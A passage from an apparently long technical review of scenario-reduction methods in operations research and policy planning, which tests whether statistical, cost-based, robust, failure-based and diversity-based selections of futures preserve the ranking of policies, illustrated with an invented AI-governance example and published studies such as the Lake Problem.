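Koo and colleagues argue that the difference arises because the Wasserstein distance multiplies each future's distance by its small probability, while clustering depends on distance alone. This can't be the whole explanation, because all 1,000 series started with equal probabilities. Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues point out that when probabilities are equal, minimising the simplest Wasserstein distance is a k-median clustering problem. The selection procedure probably explains part of the gap, since forward selection never drops a central future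 it chose early. Koo and colleagues acknowledge that they used different procedures for different distances. They didn't test whether keeping the extremes improved control of the reservoir.

In the AI example, the worst-case and regret rules depend on F6, the extreme future. Without F6, resilience's lowest score rises from 1 to 5 and its largest regret falls from 6 to 3. Resilience then ranks first under both rules, whereas licensing ranks first under both with the full set.

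### Why closeness doesn't protect a ranking

The mean rule fares no better. Forward selection down to five futures drops F6, the future in which people lose control of AI, and gives its weight to F5, in which they keep it. Both are fast-progress futures with the same openness. But licensing scores 8 in F5 and 7 in F6, while resilience falls from 5 to 1 and open access from 5 to 0. The merger therefore raises the three means by different amounts:

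| | L | R | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 5.50 | 5.00 | 4.83 |
| F6 merged into F5 | 5.67 | 5.67 | 5.67 |
| F5 merged into F6 | 5.33 | 4.33 | 4.00 |
| F3 merged into F1 | 5.33 | 4.83 | 4.67 |

All three policies tie, so the analyst can no longer rank them. If the analyst had kept F6 and dropped F5 instead, the order would have stayed the same and the gaps would have doubled. The transport cost is 0.17 for both choices, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

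F1 and F3 are three times as far apart as F5 and F6 because progress is slow in one of them and steady in the other, but the gaps between the policies are the same in both. Merging F3 into F1 therefore lowers all three policies' means by 0.17 and leaves the ranking and the gaps unchanged. Under the chosen distance, this merger counts as a change of 0.5, three times as much as merging F5 and F6, which does change the ranking.

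The error bound for transport distances holds here but is too loose to help. Open access loses five points over a distance of 1 between F5 and F6, so scores can change by up to 5 per unit of distance. Multiplying this by a transport cost of 0.17 gives a possible error of up to 0.83 in each mean. The bound therefore guarantees the order of two policies only if their means differ by more than 1.67 points, and the largest gap in the example is 0.67.

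Choosing the closest set doesn't preserve the policy ranking either. Of the 20 ways to keep three futures, four tie for the lowest transport cost, 1.33. None of the four keeps the order L, R, O, and in one of them (F1, F4 and F5), open access ranks first.

When decisions come in whole units, two distributions of futures can be arbitrarily close and still lead to very different costs. Henrion, Küchler and Römisch, in *Discrepancy distances and scenario reduction in two-stage stochastic integer programming*, give an example that amounts to the following. A buyer needs a fraction of a unit of some good. He can buy fractions at 2 per unit, up to a limited supply, or a whole unit for 1. If his need averages 0.25 and the supply always just covers it, he pays 0.5 on average. If his need exceeds the supply by even a tiny amount, he has to buy a whole unit for 1, so a very small change in the distribution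 doubles his cost.

Policies can have thresholds like this. For example, a licensing law that applies only above a set amount of computing power may score very differently in two futures just above and below that amount. For such problems, Henrion and colleagues propose another distance, defined as the largest difference between the weights that the two sets give to any region of a suitable shape. In their example, this distance stays at its maximum of 1 however small the shift. The shapes have to suit the problem, and the calculations soon become slow as the number of factors and kept futures grows.

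### Probabilities and a meaningful distance

Selecting scenarios by statistical closeness requires two inputs that power and water planners usually have. One is a probability for each future. Wind forecasters can supply thousands of equally probable scenarios based on measurements from real wind farms, whereas AI forecasters have no agreed distribution to sample from. Analysts can start with equal weights, but the results then depend on how they divided up the futures.

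The other is a distance measure that reflects what matters. Wind farm output is all measured in megawatts, so it makes sense to add up the differences between farms. The speed of AI progress and the openness of models have no common unit, and the analyst has to decide which factors to include and how much weight to give each.

Those decisions can determine the result. Suppose the analysts add a third factor, human control over AI, which they rate 0 in F6 and 10 in every other future. F5 and F6 are then 11 apart instead of 1. The closest pair becomes F1 and F3, so backward reduction starts with the harmless merger. But if the analysts also count speed double, F1 is closer to F2 than to F3. Merging F2 into F1 puts open access first, with a mean of 5.67, against 5.17 for licensing and 4.50 for resilience. The analysts would need at least a rough idea of how the policies score in each future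 to see that control belongs in the description, or that speed shouldn't count double.

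## Selection by effect on the decision

Problem-driven methods compare futures by how decisions perform in them, so the analyst doesn't need a common unit for factors such as speed and openness. If each policy scores the same in one future as in the other, the analyst can merge the two without changing any policy's average score, however different their descriptions are.

### Clustering futures by cost

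*Problem-Driven Scenario Clustering in Stochastic Optimization* (Keutchayan, Ortmann and Rei, 2021) turned this idea into a practical method. The method finds the best decision for each of the N futures as if that future were certain to happen. It then calculates how each of those N decisions would perform in every future, which gives an N-by-N table. In the licensing example, each future's best decision is one of the three policies, so the table's six rows are the rows of the score table, with some repeated.

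The next step sorts the futures into groups and picks a representative for each. One might expect the method to group futures in which the same decision loses little, but it uses a different test. It takes the decision that is best for the representative and compares its cost there with its average cost across the group. If V(r, j) is the cost in future j of the decision that is best for representative r, the method minimises

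sum over groups of (group's weight) × |V(r, r) − average of V(r, j) over the group|.

Two futures with very different costs can share a group if a third one lies between them and can represent both.

With two groups, the method leaves F1 alone and uses F4 to represent the other five futures. Licensing, the best policy in F4, scores 6 there and also averages 6 over F2 to F6, so the total discrepancy is zero. No other choice of two groups and representatives achieves that. F1 gets a weight of 1/6 and F4 a weight of 5/6, the same combination that earlier kept the order of the policies and came close to the full-set means.

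This success is partly luck, because the discrepancy of this grouping depends on the scores for open access in F1 and licensing in the other futures, but not on those for resilience. If resilience scored 3 in F5 instead of 5, open access would overtake it across the six futures, by 4.83 to 4.67. But the method would still choose F1 and F4 with the same weights and put resilience ahead, by 5.0 to 4.67.

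Keutchayan and colleagues designed the method to limit the loss from choosing the wrong decision, not to rank the alternatives. They prove that this loss is at most twice the larger of two errors in the reduced set, the error in valuing the decision that is really best and the error in valuing the decision that looks best in that set. Errors in valuing any other decision are harmless unless they make it look best. Nobody knows those two decisions in advance, so the method uses the decisions that are best for single futures instead.

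In a toy problem from the paper, the cost depends on the size of two random quantities but not on their sign, so scenarios on opposite sides of zero have nearly the same cost. K-means clustering, a statistical method, led to a decision with an average cost of 2.475, when the best possible was 1.475. The cost-based method paired the opposite scenarios and found the best decision.

The main test used a transport network whose owner must decide which links to open before knowing the demand. The table shows how often the resulting design cost at most 10% more than the best one, across 100 randomly generated problems with 75 demand scenarios each.

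| Scenarios kept | Cost-based clustering | K-means | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 29% | 6% | 0% |
| 7 | 59% | 17% | 1% |
| 10 | 86% | 36% | 1% |

The cost-based method was clearly the best, but even it usually needed more than five scenarios, which is about as many as a panel of experts could study closely. On larger networks with 25 scenarios, using this method to keep ten gave a design within 10% of the best in 92% of problems. Random choice, the next best method, did so in 60%.

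The scenarios the method kept were poor statistical summaries. They overestimated the average total demand in all 100 problems, while k-means matched it exactly. Keutchayan and colleagues conclude only that good decisions don't always require matching averages, not that matching them is useless in general.

In a second test, a planner had to place service facilities without knowing which of 1,000 possible customers would appear. The method cut 100 scenarios to one, and the resulting plans came within 3% of the best possible cost in all ten problems. A commercial solver that worked on all 100 scenarios for up to six hours left gaps of about 8% to 17%. Only 2% or 3% of the scenarios led to plans within 5% of the best. The method picked one of the three best scenarios every time, while random choice found a good one in two of the ten problems.

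### Counting the loss in both directions

*Problem-Driven Scenario Reduction Framework for Power System Stochastic Operation* (Zhuang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same table but groups futures by the losses themselves. It defines the distance between two futures as the loss from using the first future's best decision in the second, plus the loss from using the second's best decision in the first. The method then chooses the groups and representatives that minimize the weighted sum of distances.

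In the licensing example these losses are regrets. Open access, the best policy in F1, has a regret of 5 in F2, and resilience, the best in F2, has a regret of 3 in F1, so F1 and F2 are 8 apart. F1 and F3 are at distance zero because they share a best policy, and so are F4, F5 and F6. Three groups therefore give a total distance of zero, whichever future represents each group. But the choice of representative for the third group decides the ranking:

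| Futures kept (weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/2) | L | R | O | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, F2, F4 | 4.83 | 5.50 | 5.17 | R, O, L |
| F1, F2, F5 | 5.83 | 5.50 | 5.67 | L, O, R |
| F1, F2, F6 | 5.33 | 3.50 | 3.17 | L, R, O |

Licensing comes last when F4 is the representative. The distance reflects which policy wins in F4, F5 and F6 (licensing in all three), but not the margin, which is one point in F4 and six in F6.

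Zhuang and colleagues derive a bound on the loss that seems to rule this out, but it assumes that no two scenarios have the same best decision. That is more plausible for a power company, which can vary the amount it buys continuously, than for a government with six futures and only three policies, where some futures must share a best policy. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can be restrictive and suggest adding a small multiple of the ordinary distance between descriptions. With the speed and openness ratings from the previous section, this change selects F5, the most central of the three. Licensing then comes first, but open access still overtakes resilience.

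The method beat the alternatives on the problems it was built for. In one, the operator of a local electricity network decides a day ahead how much power to trade and how much storage to buy. Using six of 400 scenarios led to a decision that cost 0.09% more than the best one. The alternatives, which included two earlier decision-based methods, led to decisions that cost 0.51% to 1.71% more than the best. In a second problem, scheduling five generators, using five of 400 scenarios led to an extra cost of 0.20%, compared with 0.36% to 1.52% for the alternatives.

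The storage purchases differed much more than the costs. The best decision for all 400 scenarios was to buy 0.17 megawatt-hours, and the six chosen scenarios led to a purchase of 0.16. The statistical clustering methods kept none of the 12 worst-case scenarios and led to purchases of at most 0.04. Another approach picked the six scenarios with the most extreme statistics, but only three were among the worst for the operator, and the resulting purchase was 0.58. So buying no storage and buying more than three times the best amount can both result in a loss of less than 2%.

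Zhuang and colleagues deliberately added a fixed number of bad scenarios to the set behind these figures, which probably made the statistical methods look worse. Their method also can't handle scoring rules that need several futures at once, such as the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. It is faster than the earlier clustering, which Zhuang and colleagues say failed to finish within three hours on the storage problem. Once their method had the table, it grouped the 400 scenarios in under three seconds.

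### Worst-case problems

Robust optimisation looks for the decision with the lowest worst-case cost. *Problem-Driven Scenario Reduction and Scenario Approximation for Robust Optimization* (Fairbrother, Goerigk and Khosravi, 2024) distinguishes two aims that other work often conflates. An optimality-sufficient set of scenarios preserves the best decision and its worst-case cost, while a sufficient set preserves the worst-case cost of every available decision, and therefore the whole worst-case ranking. In the licensing example, F1 and F6 form a sufficient set.

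Finding the smallest sufficient set is a covering problem. Each future covers the policies that do worst in it, and the analyst wants the fewest futures that together cover every policy. This is easy by hand for three policies, but Fairbrother and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Their experiments show how much it helps to know which decisions are available. In one, a traveller crosses a road network with two layers of three junctions, which allows nine routes, and there are 100 random scenarios for the cost of each road. The first test ignores which routes are available and drops a scenario only if some kept scenario is at least as costly on every road. It removed 0.4% of the scenarios on average. The second test drops a scenario if, for each route, some kept scenario makes that route at least as costly. It removed 91.6%.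 With six junctions per layer and 36 routes, the two figures were 0% and 74%. The second test removed more scenarios when there were fewer routes, which is encouraging for a government with a short list of policies.

When an exact reduction would keep too many scenarios, the analyst can accept a limited loss. *Optimal Scenario Reduction for One- and Two-Stage Robust Optimization* shows how to calculate the limit. Suppose two items cost 4 and 2 in one scenario, and 2 and 3 in another. Averaging the scenarios with weights 0.6 and 0.4 gives costs of 3.2 and 2.4. Multiplying these by 1.25 gives 4 and 3, which are at least as high as each item's cost in either scenario. The cheapest decision under the averaged costs therefore has a worst-case cost at most 25% above the lowest possible worst-case cost.

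When N scenarios are cut to K, some set of K blends always guarantees a worst-case cost within a factor of N/K, rounded up, of the best possible. For 100 scenarios cut to five, that factor is 20, which is useless, but the factor calculated for particular data can be far smaller. In one two-dimensional example, three real scenarios out of 20 guaranteed a factor of 1.042. However, restricting the choice to real scenarios can leave no finite guarantee, as when the first item has zero cost in one scenario, the second has zero cost in the other, and only one scenario is kept.

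The same study comes closer than most to testing whether a ranking is preserved. It reduced 100 scenarios to five, drew random decisions, and measured the correlation between their worst-case costs under the full set and under the five, for four kinds of cost data.

| Cost data | Method with a guarantee | K-means |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 98.2% | 95.5% |
| Uniformly random, with outliers | 99.1% | 86.1% |
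| Three items above their normal cost | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Scenarios of similar overall size | 97.0% | 83.0% |

As *Optimal Scenario Reduction for One- and Two-Stage Robust Optimization* points out, a perfect correlation would mean the decisions rank the same way, but with a correlation of 98%, close decisions could still swap places. The test was also fairly easy. Each figure pools 50 separate sets of scenarios, and a random decision that uses more of every item costs more in any scenario, which raises the correlation whichever five scenarios are kept.

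K-means sometimes did better when the researchers instead judged each method by the decision it led to. In one two-stage problem, where the decision-maker can act again after learning the costs, k-means often gave better decisions when only a few scenarios remained. It could average several scenarios into a new one, while the competing method had to keep real scenarios. Analysts who write scenarios as stories can't average them this way.

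### A program for keeping the order

An analyst who wants the whole ranking under the mean rule can turn the definition of rank preservation into an optimisation problem. Choose at most k futures, and a weight w(f) for each, so as to make t as large as possible, subject to

sum over kept futures of w(f) × [s(p, f) − s(q, f)] ≥ t

for every policy p and the policy q ranked just below it. The weights can't be negative and must sum to one. If the best t is positive, the reduced set keeps the full order, and t is the smallest gap between neighbouring policies.

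In the example with k = 2, the program picks F2, where people misuse open models, with a weight of 5/13, and F6, where control is lost, with a weight of 8/13. Both gaps are then 2.54. Allowing a third future doesn't improve on this. With m policies, at most m − 1 futures are needed to reach the largest possible margin, while reproducing every gap exactly may take m. If no two policies tie on the full set, the largest margin is positive, so some set of at most m − 1 futures keeps the order.

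This selection preserves the order of the policies but exaggerates the gaps between them. Licensing's lead over resilience grows to five times its true size, and resilience's lead over open access to fifteen times. A government that needs the gaps as well as the order can instead choose the futures and weights that minimise the largest error in any gap. With two futures, this second program selects F1 and F4, neither of which the first program selected.

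| | Weights | L minus R | R minus O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 1/6 each | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Largest margin | F2: 5/13, F6: 8/13 | 2.54 | 2.54 |
| Closest gaps | F1: 4/21, F4: 17/21 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

The version with the closest gaps shows more accurately how near the policies are to each other, but small changes in the scores can alter its ranking. If experts studied F1 and F4 and their scores differed from the original ones by a little over 0.12, resilience and open access could swap ranks. With F2 and F6, the order would stay the same for any errors smaller than 1.27.

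Because of that stability, careful scoring of F2 and F6 will probably reproduce the order the analyst started with, even if that order was wrong. Across the full set, resilience leads open access by only 0.17, so small errors in the original scores could have wrongly put it ahead. The program would then have chosen futures in which that mistaken lead looks comfortable.

### Needing the answer first

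Many of these methods need scores for every future before they can choose any. Fairbrother and colleagues give an extreme case in which a single invented scenario preserves the best decision by making everything that decision uses cheap and everything else expensive. Writing that scenario requires already knowing the best decision, so they use sufficient sets instead.

This circularity is less of a problem in operations research than it looks. A network owner has an enormous number of possible designs, and searching them with all the scenarios at once is much harder than solving each scenario separately. For the networks with 75 scenarios, Keutchayan and colleagues filled the whole table in 4 to 11 seconds. Zhuang and colleagues needed 160,000 small calculations for 400 scenarios, but they estimate that running these in parallel on 100 processors would take about eight minutes in total.

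By contrast, a government comparing three policies has almost nothing to search. Most of the work is filling in the table, because each cell takes human judgement.

Analysts can avoid this by using rough scores to choose the futures, and Keutchayan and colleagues offer some evidence that this can work. In the facility problem, they filled the table using a simplified version that allowed fractional values for whole-number decisions, and the scenario they chose still led to plans within 3% of the best. A single analyst could do something similar for AI futures. Scoring three policies in 729 futures requires 2,187 scores, which would take about 36 hours at a minute each.

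But a simplified mathematical problem keeps much of the structure of the original, while a hurried analyst may make the same mistake throughout. Suppose he underrates the damage from losing control and scores resilience 5 in F6 instead of 1. Resilience's mean score rises to 5.67, which puts it ahead of licensing in first place. The order-keeping program, with k = 2, selects F2 with a weight of 0.9 and F6 with a weight of 0.1. Experts who studied those two futures would correct the score in F6, but resilience would still lead licensing by 7.3 to 5.2, so the study would confirm the wrong ranking.

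In this case, putting the corrected score back into the full table and choosing again restores licensing to first place. So it makes sense to use careful scores to test the rough ones before using them to rank policies. A four-point correction in one future is also a reason to distrust the rough scores in similar futures.

When there are too many possible policies to list, a pool of trial policies can stand in for them. One option is to pool the decisions that are best for single futures. Fairbrother and colleagues instead build the pool in steps. They choose a reduced set of futures that works for a few candidate decisions, search for a decision whose worst case the set understates too much, add that decision to the pool, and repeat until the search finds none. A government could imitate this by asking critics to propose policies that it would misjudge if it considered only the chosen futures,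 such as the treaty that ranked last in a reduced set and first in the full one.

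## Selection by policy failure, rank reversal and diversity

Planners working under deep uncertainty have no agreed probabilities to preserve, so they choose futures by other criteria. Some look for the conditions under which a policy fails, some for the point at which two policies swap ranks, and others for a set of futures that differ as much as possible.

### Boxing in the failures

Scenario discovery starts from bad outcomes and works back to the conditions that produce them, reversing the usual order of scenario planning (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026, *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*). Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, developed the method in the 2000s, and Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert published a standard account in 2010.

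The analyst first simulates a policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, varying all the uncertain factors, then sets a threshold for failure, such as a maximum cost, and marks every run that crosses it. An algorithm then searches for a simple rule that picks out most of the failures and few of the successes. If the rule limits a few factors to certain ranges, the scenario is the box those ranges define in the space of possible futures.

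Coverage and density measure how good a box is. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box, and density is the share of the futures inside it that are failures. Suppose a policy in the licensing example fails when it scores below 5. Open access then fails in F2, F4 and F6. The box "speed of 6 or more" contains F4, F5 and F6, so it has two of the three failures (coverage 67%), and two of its three futures are failures (density 67%). Narrowing the box to a speed of 10 leaves only F6, which raises density to 100% but cuts coverage to 33%.

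Most analysts find boxes with the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. PRIM starts with one box that contains every future. At each step, it cuts a thin slice from one end of one factor's range, choosing the cut that most improves the box, usually by raising its density. After many cuts, it pastes back any slices that would improve the box. This produces a series of ever smaller boxes, from which the analyst chooses one.

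*Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the widely used EMA Workbench software package, applies PRIM to Bryant and Lempert's data. They simulated an energy policy in 882 futures, varying nine factors, and the policy failed in 89 of them.

| Box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 882 | 89 | 100% | 10% |
| Limits on three factors | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% |
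| Limits on four factors | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% |
| Limits on six factors | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |

The tutorial's final box has three factors, because the limit on the fourth was not statistically significant. The policy tends to fail when biomass is scarce, its backstop price is high and demand responds weakly to price. This description is short enough to explain to a minister, which the six-factor box probably isn't. But 21 failures lie outside the three-factor box, and PRIM found no acceptable second box for them, so a single scenario based on this analysis would leave out almost a quarter of the known failures.

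PRIM can also miss the best box. It improves a box in small steps, so it can stop at one that no small step improves, even if a better one exists elsewhere (Kwakkel and Cunningham, 2016, *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*). Ter Horst and colleagues tested a newer algorithm that can draw slanted boundaries, and it did not outperform PRIM.

The more serious limitation for ranking policies is that each box describes where one policy fails. Eker and Kwakkel warn that policies can have very different weaknesses, so an analyst who selects futures using only one policy may overlook other policies that are highly robust. One policy's failure also doesn't mean that another would do better. For example, resilience and open access both fail in F6, where they differ by only one point.

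### Where two policies change places

A more direct approach is to look for assumptions that would reverse a ranking. In *Crossover point scenarios*, Guillaume uses the title term for combinations of values at which two options are equally good. These points form a boundary between the values that favor one option and those that favor the other.

Ravalico, Dandy and Maier (2010), in *Management Option Rank Equivalence (MORE)*, use numerical optimisation to find the smallest and largest changes in a model's inputs that alter the ranking of the options. If x₀ stands for the current assumptions and V(p, x) for the value of policy p under assumptions x, the smallest change that makes policies p and q equal solves

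minimise the distance from x to x₀, subject to V(p, x) = V(q, x).

When only one factor varies and the gap between the policies shrinks at a steady rate as it changes, the policies tie once the factor has changed by the current gap divided by that rate.

Suppose the scores in the licensing example change steadily along a straight line from F1, where the speed of AI progress is 2, to F6, where it is 10. Licensing rises from 3 to 7, resilience falls from 5 to 1 and open access falls from 8 to 0. The ranking changes three times along the way:

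| Speed | Order |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | O, R, L |
| 4 to 5.33 | O, L, R |
| 5.33 to 8 | L, O, R |
| 8 to 10 | L, R, O |

If the government's best guess is a speed of 5, open access leads licensing by 0.5. Each extra point of speed shifts the gap by 1.5 in favour of licensing, so an increase of a third of a point makes the two policies equal. Forecasters who can't estimate speed to within a third of a point can't say which policy is better. Ravalico and colleagues propose using their method to show whether people know a model's inputs well enough to rank the options. They demonstrated the method on a model of flow and salinity in Australia's River Murray.

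With several factors, "smallest" again depends on the choice of distance, and there are usually infinitely many crossover points. *Robust discrimination between uncertain management alternatives by iterative reflection on crossover points* (Guillaume, Arshad and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to compare options without specifying the uncertainty in the inputs beforehand. The method picks out single crossover points of greatest concern, according to *Scenario techniques for energy and environmental research* (Guivarch, Lempert and Trutnevyte, 2017). People are meant to use it repeatedly, questioning the recommendation each time. One of its two test cases compared the costs and benefits of storing water underground on a hypothetical Australian farm.

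Futures on either side of a boundary are more informative about a ranking than futures in which every policy does equally well or badly. Under the mean rule, a future contributes its weight times the difference between two policies' scores to the gap between their means, so it contributes nothing if the scores are equal. If the government added F7, a catastrophe in which all three policies score 0, every mean would fall by a seventh and the order would stay the same. Under the worst-case rule, F7 would be every policy's worst future, so all three would tie at 0.

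But futures near a boundary don't show how much the policies' scores differ far from it. F3 and F4 have similar speeds, 5 and 6, but resilience beats licensing in one and loses to it in the other. Averaging them gives 5 for licensing, 5.5 for resilience and 6.5 for open access, the reverse of the full-set order. The pair leaves out F6, where licensing leads resilience by six points. F3 and F4 are still useful for focusing the debate on conditions like the speed of progress, as long as nobody uses their average to rank the policies.

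### Combining vulnerability with diversity

A set chosen only for failures may contain several versions of the same disaster, while a set chosen only for variety may contain futures that don't trouble any policy. Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016), in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, were the first to join the two criteria in an optimisation. Eker and Kwakkel, who adopted the diversity measure, give it as

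diversity = (1 − w) × smallest distance between any two futures in the set + w × average distance between them,

where w is a number from 0 to 1 that the analyst chooses.

The measure needs both the average distance and the smallest distance. Suppose we choose four points on a line from 0 to 10. The average distance is largest, at 6.67, when two points sit at each end, but then each point has a duplicate and the smallest distance is zero. Four evenly spaced points have a lower average distance, 5.56, but their smallest distance is 3.33. With w = 0.5, the evenly spaced set scores 4.44 and the set with duplicates scores 3.33.

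Carlsen and colleagues applied their method to planning climate-resilient infrastructure in the Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins in Africa. They introduced the criteria one at a time to see how each affected the choice of scenarios, and concluded that combining them can make selection systematic and transparent. Transparency is an advantage over a team picking its favourites because critics can see which criterion brought a scenario in, but a transparent selection can still change how the policies rank.

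Eker and Kwakkel used a similar method to design policies. Their test case was the polluted lake used in other robustness studies, where a town profits from releasing phosphorus but may damage the lake irreversibly. Analysts often search for good policies under a single reference scenario and only then test them under others. They may therefore never test a policy that is slightly worse in the reference scenario but much more robust.

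They ran five random policies through the same 500 futures, which gave 2,500 cases. They kept the 206 cases that fell in the worse half on all four objectives: pollution, economic benefit, policy stability and reliability. They then used a computer to compare about 72 million groups of four cases and chose the most diverse group, measuring distance by outcomes and setting w at 0.5.

An optimisation algorithm searched for policies under each of the four scenarios and under the reference scenario. Eker and Kwakkel dropped policies with a reliability of 80% or less, which left 37 from the four scenarios and 13 from the reference scenario. They then tested every remaining policy in 1,000 futures. The policies from the four scenarios covered a wider range of trade-offs, and many were more robust than those from the reference scenario, except on pollution.

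Four scenarios picked at random did about as well as the carefully chosen ones. They produced 53 policies after the same reliability test. Each group had one policy in the better half on all four objectives when robustness meant a good average with little variation, and two when it meant a low maximum regret. The carefully chosen scenarios had a higher share of good policies, but only because they produced fewer policies. Eker and Kwakkel used just one random group, which may have been lucky, and they suggest that features of the lake model might explain the result. The experiment is good evidence for using more than one scenario, but only weak evidence that they need to be chosen carefully.

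The choice of scenarios matters more in other problems. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* examines reservoir management in Tanzania's Rufiji River basin. The best designs differed in important ways between groups of climate scenarios.

### Diversity of description and diversity of effect

A varied set of stories may test policies in only a few ways. Guivarch and colleagues describe a study in which high emissions occurred with both high and low growth in income per person, so two scenarios with opposite economic stories could test a climate policy against much the same emissions. They also note that sampling a model's inputs widely doesn't guarantee covering the full range of its outputs.

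Measuring diversity by outcomes doesn't guarantee that the ranking is preserved either. In the licensing example, F3 and F6 differ most when the differences in each policy's score are added up. The policies' mean scores across that pair are 5.5 for licensing, 3.5 for resilience and 4.5 for open access, so resilience and open access change places, as they do with F1 and F6. F2 and F6 have the most different descriptions, and that pair happens to keep the order.

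The most useful kind of difference between scenarios may be conflict, where a change to the plan that helps in one scenario hurts in another. In *Reducing the set of considered scenarios in robust optimization of intensity-modulated proton therapy*, Bengtsson (2025) tested this idea on treatment plans for six lung cancer patients. Proton beams deliver most of their dose at a particular depth, so small errors can make them miss the tumour. Bengtsson combined ten breathing phases, seven possible patient positions and three assumptions about tissue density into 210 scenarios, and sought the plan with the best worst-case result.

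In principle, only the scenarios that tie for worst under the best plan matter, and the rest can be dropped. Bengtsson found between 33 and 80 such scenarios per patient, and plans based on them alone scored within 0.5% of plans based on all 210. But finding them required solving the full problem very precisely. When he solved it roughly, the same procedure picked only 2 to 20 scenarios, and the resulting plans were between 25% and almost 9,800% worse.

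He then compared three ways of choosing 24 scenarios without first solving the full problem. The first was to pick extreme positions, densities and breathing phases by hand. The second was to maximise the differences in the doses the patient would receive. The third was to choose scenarios whose gradients pointed in the most different directions. A gradient shows how a small change to the plan would affect its result in a given scenario.

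For two of the six patients, the hand-picked scenarios led to plans many times worse than those from the other methods. The dose-based set did particularly badly for another patient. The gradient-based set was the most consistent, falling slightly behind the others for only one patient. This evidence is only suggestive because it covers six patients and one kind of treatment, but it does show that an expert's sense of which scenarios are extreme can be a poor guide to which ones constrain the plan.

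Bengtsson also tried building the set gradually, by finding a plan for a few scenarios, checking it against all the others, adding some of those where it does worst, and repeating. For five patients, this took an average of 6% to 15% of the time needed to reach the same quality using all 210 scenarios from the start, and 35% for the sixth. Part of this advantage came from the full method slowing down late in the process. At an earlier stage, the gradual method needed 30% to 48% of the full method's time.

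For a fixed list of policies, two futures conflict most directly when the policies rank in opposite orders in them, as in F1 and F4. These two make a sensible pair to study, but the policies' combined ranking depends on the weight given to each future, and finding a conflict doesn't determine what those weights should be.

### Averaging over a stress test

Futures chosen because a policy fails in them are a biased sample. Scenario discovery usually starts with a policy the government is already considering. In the example, that would be licensing, which leads under all three scoring rules. Licensing scores below 5 in F1 and F3, the pair that completely reverses the ranking. So the policy that received the most scrutiny drops from first to last because of how the analyst chose the futures.

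Testing every policy equally doesn't remove the bias. If the analyst keeps every future in which at least one policy fails, only F5 drops out, and licensing and resilience then tie at 5.0. All three policies pass in F5, so dividing results into passes and failures hides the fact that licensing scores 8 there and the other two score 5.

Weighting the scenarios can correct part of the problem. In Bryant and Lempert's data, the three-factor box contains 11% of the futures. A report with one scenario from inside the box and one from outside, weighted equally, would count the box at more than four times its share. Weights of 11% and 89% would fix that, though these shares reflect the ranges the analysts chose to simulate and aren't probabilities. The gaps between the policies in each scenario must also be typical of the futures it represents. In the licensing example, F1 could represent the two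 futures where licensing fails, with a weight of 1/3, and one of the other four futures could represent the rest, with a weight of 2/3. Licensing comes first if the second future is F5 or F6, but no choice of second future keeps the full ranking.

Defenders of these methods can reply that stress-test results shouldn't be averaged. Bryant's *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* describes the methods' purpose as finding the conditions that lead to unacceptable outcomes, so that decision-makers can hedge against them. An engineer who tests a bridge under extreme loads isn't estimating the average load. This seems a good answer to the charge of bias, unless the published report lists the scenarios side by side with a score for each policy, because readers will then average the scores anyway.

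Even when the goal is to improve a policy, the analyst needs to return to the full set of futures. Suppose the government exempts small developers from licensing, which raises its score to 5 in both F1 and F3 but lowers it by one point in F2 and F6, because some dangerous models escape control. The average improves by 1.5 points across the two stress-test futures but by only 0.17 across all six, from 5.5 to 5.67, and licensing now fails in F2, where it scores 4.

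## Tests of whether rankings survive

The licensing example shows that dropping futures can change a ranking, but its numbers are invented, so it can't show how often this happens. In 2020 McPhail and colleagues published what they call the first quantification of the effect. They used the Lake Problem, the model of a town and its polluted lake that Eker and Kwakkel also used to test their scenarios.

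### The Lake Problem

Each policy sets how much pollution the town releases in each of the next 100 years. McPhail and colleagues judged the policies on three measures: the highest phosphorus concentration, the economic benefit, and reliability, which is the share of time that pollution stays below a critical threshold. Each future combines five uncertain inputs: the mean and variability of natural pollution inflows, the rates at which the lake removes and recycles pollution, and the discount rate for economic benefits.

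The researchers generated 18,000 futures and divided them into sets of 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100. They write that they analysed 300 sets for each of three ways of spreading the futures (uniform, targeted and diverse), but their totals fit 300 sets in all. Uniform sets cover the whole range of inputs evenly. McPhail's doctoral thesis, *Towards a better understanding of scenarios and robustness for the long-term planning* (2020), which includes the study, describes how the other two types were made. Targeted sets follow a line from the worst value of every input to the best, with random noise. Diverse sets form four clusters along the same line.

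The study scored 4,611 policies in every future, producing almost 249 million scores. It applied its scoring rules to each set and compared the resulting rankings using tau-b. The text mentions ten scoring rules, but the table lists eleven, which is consistent with the reported number of results.

A policy's value under a given rule often differed by more than 10% between two kinds of set, but the rankings mostly stayed the same. Larger sets did not noticeably improve the agreement between rankings. Values differed least between uniform and targeted sets, which both include futures at every level of performance, whereas clustered sets can miss some. Phosphorus and reliability, which change abruptly at the pollution threshold, were more sensitive to the choice of set than economic benefit, which changes smoothly.

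McPhail and colleagues explain that the values changed, but not much relative to one another. The structure of the problem probably helps, because a policy that releases less pollution than another in every year leaves less phosphorus in the lake in every future. No choice of futures can reverse their order on that measure, although the threshold can make the gap between them much larger. The rank of a plan to restore the lake after it passes the threshold would depend more on which futures were chosen, because the plan would be wasted money in some and the best option in others. The study included no such plan, as all 4,611 policies were fixed schedules of annual releases.

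The researchers also ranked the policies on each measure separately. A town has to weigh clean water against money, and a ranking that combines the two can change even if both separate rankings stay the same.

The 4,611 policies form about 10.6 million pairs, so even a tau of 0.9 would leave more than 500,000 of them in a different order. Some of those pairs could involve the few policies the town is seriously considering.

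### Rules that broke the pattern

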